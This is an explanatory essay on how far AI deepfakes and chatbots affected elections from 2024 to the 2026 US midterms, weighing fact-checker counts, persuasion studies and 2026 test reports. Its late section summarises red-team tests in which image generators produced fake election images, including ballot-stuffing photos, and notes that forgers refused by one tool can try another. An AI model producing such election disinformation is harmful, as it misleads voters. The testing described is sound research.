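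*Deep Fakes* warned that authentication systems would be of limited use until the main platforms adopted one and users could not get around it. It also foresaw an "alibi service" that people afraid of fakes would use to record their lives continuously, so that they could prove where they had been and what they had said. This would greatly reduce privacy. Partial adoption of authentication creates another problem, because once most new phones attach a provenance record, a politician can cast doubt on a damaging video by pointing out that it has none, even if the witness filmed it on an old phone.

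## Threat or hype, from the 2024 results to the 2026 midterms

After the 2024 presidential election, the Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* compared predictions about AI with what had happened. It concluded that the worst cases, such as vast AI-assisted disinformation campaigns and attacks on election infrastructure, "did not come to pass". Nobody had identified a "direct, quantifiable impact" on the outcome of any election. But the Center expected larger effects in future and held that deepfakes were already eroding public trust.

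The Center could point to real incidents besides the New Hampshire robocall. A former Florida deputy sheriff working from Russia helped make and spread fake videos, including one that falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of assault. In India, deepfakes of celebrities criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi went viral on WhatsApp and YouTube.

### How common the fakes were

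Fact-checkers seldom encountered deepfakes during the 2024 elections, which suggests that deepfakes were not widespread. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, gathered counts from several countries. The American count comes from the News Literacy Project, an educational group, and the last comes from the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts.

| Place or organisation | Items counted | Share made with AI |
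|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | under 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Britain's Alan Turing Institute instead counted individual cases, and confirmed 16 viral examples of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined.

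These counts are good evidence that AI was not the main source of election lies. They measure harm less well, because a fake that ten people saw counts the same as one that reached millions. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, from December 2024, looked at the biggest false stories of the American campaign. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School said AI had not driven either of two major ones in the final weeks: the invented claims about people eating pets and the falsehoods about federal relief after Hurricanes Milton and Helene.

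### Why the sceptics expected little

Simon and Altay accept that AI makes convincing lies easy to produce, and that liars probably gain more from this than news organisations, which have reputations to protect. But they doubt that the resulting fakes have much effect. Voters already see more political messages than they can take in, so each new fake has to compete for their attention. The people who watch it are often those who went looking for something like it and already agree with its message. They already had plenty of false stories, and a mislabelled photograph satisfies them as well as a polished deepfake.

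The fake then has to change someone's mind, and sceptics can cite a large body of research on political persuasion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. A third team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no detectable effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates.

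This research applies more to fakes that attack a candidate than to those that suppress votes, because a voter who believes a false polling date can turn up on the wrong day without changing her opinions. The more reassuring evidence about vote suppression is that few such fakes came to light. PolitiFact noted that the Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

Simon and Altay reason that if AI fakes had swayed many voters, the polls would have diverged from the results or turnout would have looked odd. They conclude that the evidence excludes "strong, measurable effects" but not subtle ones. A subtle effect could decide a close race. Polls often miss by a couple of points, so they could not reveal a fake that moved the result by half a point.

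Slovakia's 2023 election is still the usual example of a fake that may have affected the result. Simon and Altay quote two researchers, Nadal and Jančárik, who call that explanation "reductive" because it overlooks public demand for the winning candidate's message. That demand plausibly explains why he did well, but the recording could still have helped him a little.

### The 78 cases

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They judged whether each item's maker intended to deceive. For the deceptive items, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

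They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently just wanted better campaign material. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. A forger could have made something similar to each of the deceptive items without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

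The result is less reassuring than it first seems. An early version of the essay said that most AI use was not deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan later corrected "most" to "half". Four of the 78 cases were financial scams, and of the 74 political cases that remain, 35 (47%) were deceptive. The classification also depends on intent, so a chatbot that gives a voter wrong information counts as not deceptive.

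The cost estimates are strong evidence against the claim that AI made election forgery possible, but weaker evidence against the argument from scale, which is about producing many versions of a fake. At $300 each, a hundred handmade recordings would cost $30,000, while software could produce them for very little. This saving matters only to someone who wants that many versions, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe no such operation among their cases.

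### The fakes nobody noticed

In the comments on Kapoor and Narayanan's website, a reader who contributes to WIRED objected that the database contained only known AI content. The reader wrote that people make AI content every day that nobody recognises as AI, so the sample could not support a firm conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that such a low total could mean either that deepfakes were a small problem or that the database was missing many of them, but noted that a list kept by the German Marshall Fund had a similar number, 133, though it started earlier.

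The second list offers little reassurance, since both lists depend on someone noticing the fakes. But the objection is stronger against some counts than others. A fact-checker who traces a misleading photograph to the real event it came from has ruled out undetected AI. For AI to account for half of the American misinformation in the table, the News Literacy Project would have to have missed it in 44 of every 100 items. That seems unlikely, since the most common trick was to take real material out of context.

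Fakes that nobody questioned are harder to rule out, because no count includes them. A fake that reaches millions will probably reach someone who checks it. One sent to a few hundred voters by phone or private message may not, and a few hundred votes can matter in a local race.

### Demand or restraint

The sceptics attribute the lack of disruption from deepfakes in 2024 mainly to voters' limited attention and limited appetite for fakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) instead found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because hidden attacks carried legal and reputational risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a policy group, interviewed campaign professionals and concluded in November 2025 that AI companies' rules had also helped prevent abuse.

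Those rules may have kept many fakes from being made. Greene and colleagues (2025) report that in the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main parties' presidential tickets. Many of the requests may have been jokes, but the low number of fakes in circulation was not simply due to a lack of interest in making them.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If voters' attention and appetite limit the danger, better software should change little, but if the limit is restraint by campaigns and companies, the danger grows as soon as either stops holding back. CDT thought they had begun to do so, and that the norms were crumbling just as image generation and voice cloning improved. Its analyst Isabel Linzer said that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up", as quoted in Route Fifty's *AI’s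 elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

### Whether lost trust is the real harm

The Brennan Center also argued that counting changed votes misses much of the damage. In its view, deepfakes make it harder to tell fact from fiction, intensify polarisation and undermine confidence in democratic institutions, and they can do all of this without changing any votes.

Some evidence supports parts of this claim. A small German experiment cited in *Don't Panic Yet* found that people who had seen deepfakes trusted all kinds of media less, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. Daniel Schiff, who helped run the liar's dividend experiments, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" in 2024.

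Simon and Altay doubt that this amounts to general distrust. People judge a video partly by who shares it, so they may respond to fakes by relying more on sources they already trust. Confidence in the news also depends on party loyalty and habit, which have little to do with AI. They cite a meta-analysis, co-written by Altay, of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This supports the sceptics' view that voters are hard to fool, but it also gives some support to the Center, which fears that deepfakes will encourage excessive doubt.

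The claim about trust would be impossible to refute if every fall in confidence were blamed on AI. To test it, researchers could follow the same voters through a campaign, record which fakes they saw, and check whether they became less willing to believe genuine material, such as a county's notice of polling hours or a certified result. If voters came to doubt only the fakes, that would be an improvement. Researchers would also have to account for party, because supporters of a losing candidate tend to trust elections less. If confidence fell just as far among similar people who had seen few fakes, exposure to fakes would be an unlikely cause. The Center's assessment cites no study of this kind.

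### The advertisements of the midterm campaign

Thessalia Merivaki, who studies elections at Georgetown University, told the Southern Maryland Chronicle in May 2026 that false information had become easier to produce and spread than in either of the two previous years. She worried most about the days close to the vote. In Utah, someone had already posted an AI-generated image of fake election results before the polls closed. Route Fifty reports that the state's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters not to be fooled.

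The larger change was in open campaigning. Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, an article for the progressive news site Truthout, that spending on such ads in the midterm cycle had passed $137 million by mid-October 2026. According to Walker, the vast majority of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Advertisers spent about ten times as much, $1.35 billion, on Google and Meta alone during the 2024 presidential election. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover different kinds of election and perhaps different media, but AI advertising had become a regular campaign expense.

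A campaign can pay to show a deepfake to voters, which removes one obstacle the sceptics stressed, the need for an anonymous forger to find an audience. The campaign still has to persuade the people it reaches, and experiments on ordinary advertisements suggest that this is difficult. Those experiments did not test realistic scenes of things an opponent never did, so deepfake advertisements could have a larger effect.

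The spending also bears on the argument about restraint. An obviously artificial attack fits the account in *Generative Propaganda*, since its makers run less risk of a fraud complaint. A realistic one would suggest that campaigns no longer fear the consequences. State laws gave them limited reason to be afraid, since most laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, The American Prospect reported in April 2026. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University called such legislation "a noble effort" but said the technology was moving too fast for it.

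### The tests of 2026

In August 2026 the Brennan Center published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a report on chatbots and image generators. Lawrence Norden, one of its authors, discussed it with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. As Hendrix observed, millions of people now use chatbots both to look up election information and to create it, so a chatbot's errors can mislead voters even when nobody has made a fake.

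When the Center's researchers tested chatbots on common conspiracy theories, including rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, the chatbots consistently pushed back, Ahmed reports. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard got a similar result in a separate test, using 30 questions they wrote based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. Chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), though some of the AI summaries that appear above search results called for more caution.

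Chatbots were less dependable on practical details of voting. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD judged that 12% of answers could seriously mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which in two answers gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. Although this was an error rather than disinformation, a voter who trusted it would have missed the election, as would one who believed the Ohio flyers of 2004.

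The image generators gave more cause for concern. In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated the Center's spring tests on six of them and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). The benefit to voters is limited because a forger who is refused by one company's product can try another's. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa on researchers' tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Such a picture could serve as false evidence of fraud even if it shows no real person.

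Weak safeguards do not necessarily lead to a flood of fakes, though. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested popular image tools with 40 prompts, and its report *Fake Image Factories* found that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Even so, the flood that people feared did not follow. Tests like these measure what people could make, but they are little evidence of how many people will make it or whether voters will believe it.

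The midterms took place on November 3, 2026. The figures on advertising and safeguards all date from before then, so they don't measure any effect on the vote.

Two days after the vote, the Center published an outside contributor's article on a different use of AI, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026). Bayar warned that a campaign's chatbot might give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. A label on an advertisement would not prevent that, because the software writes each reply during the conversation.
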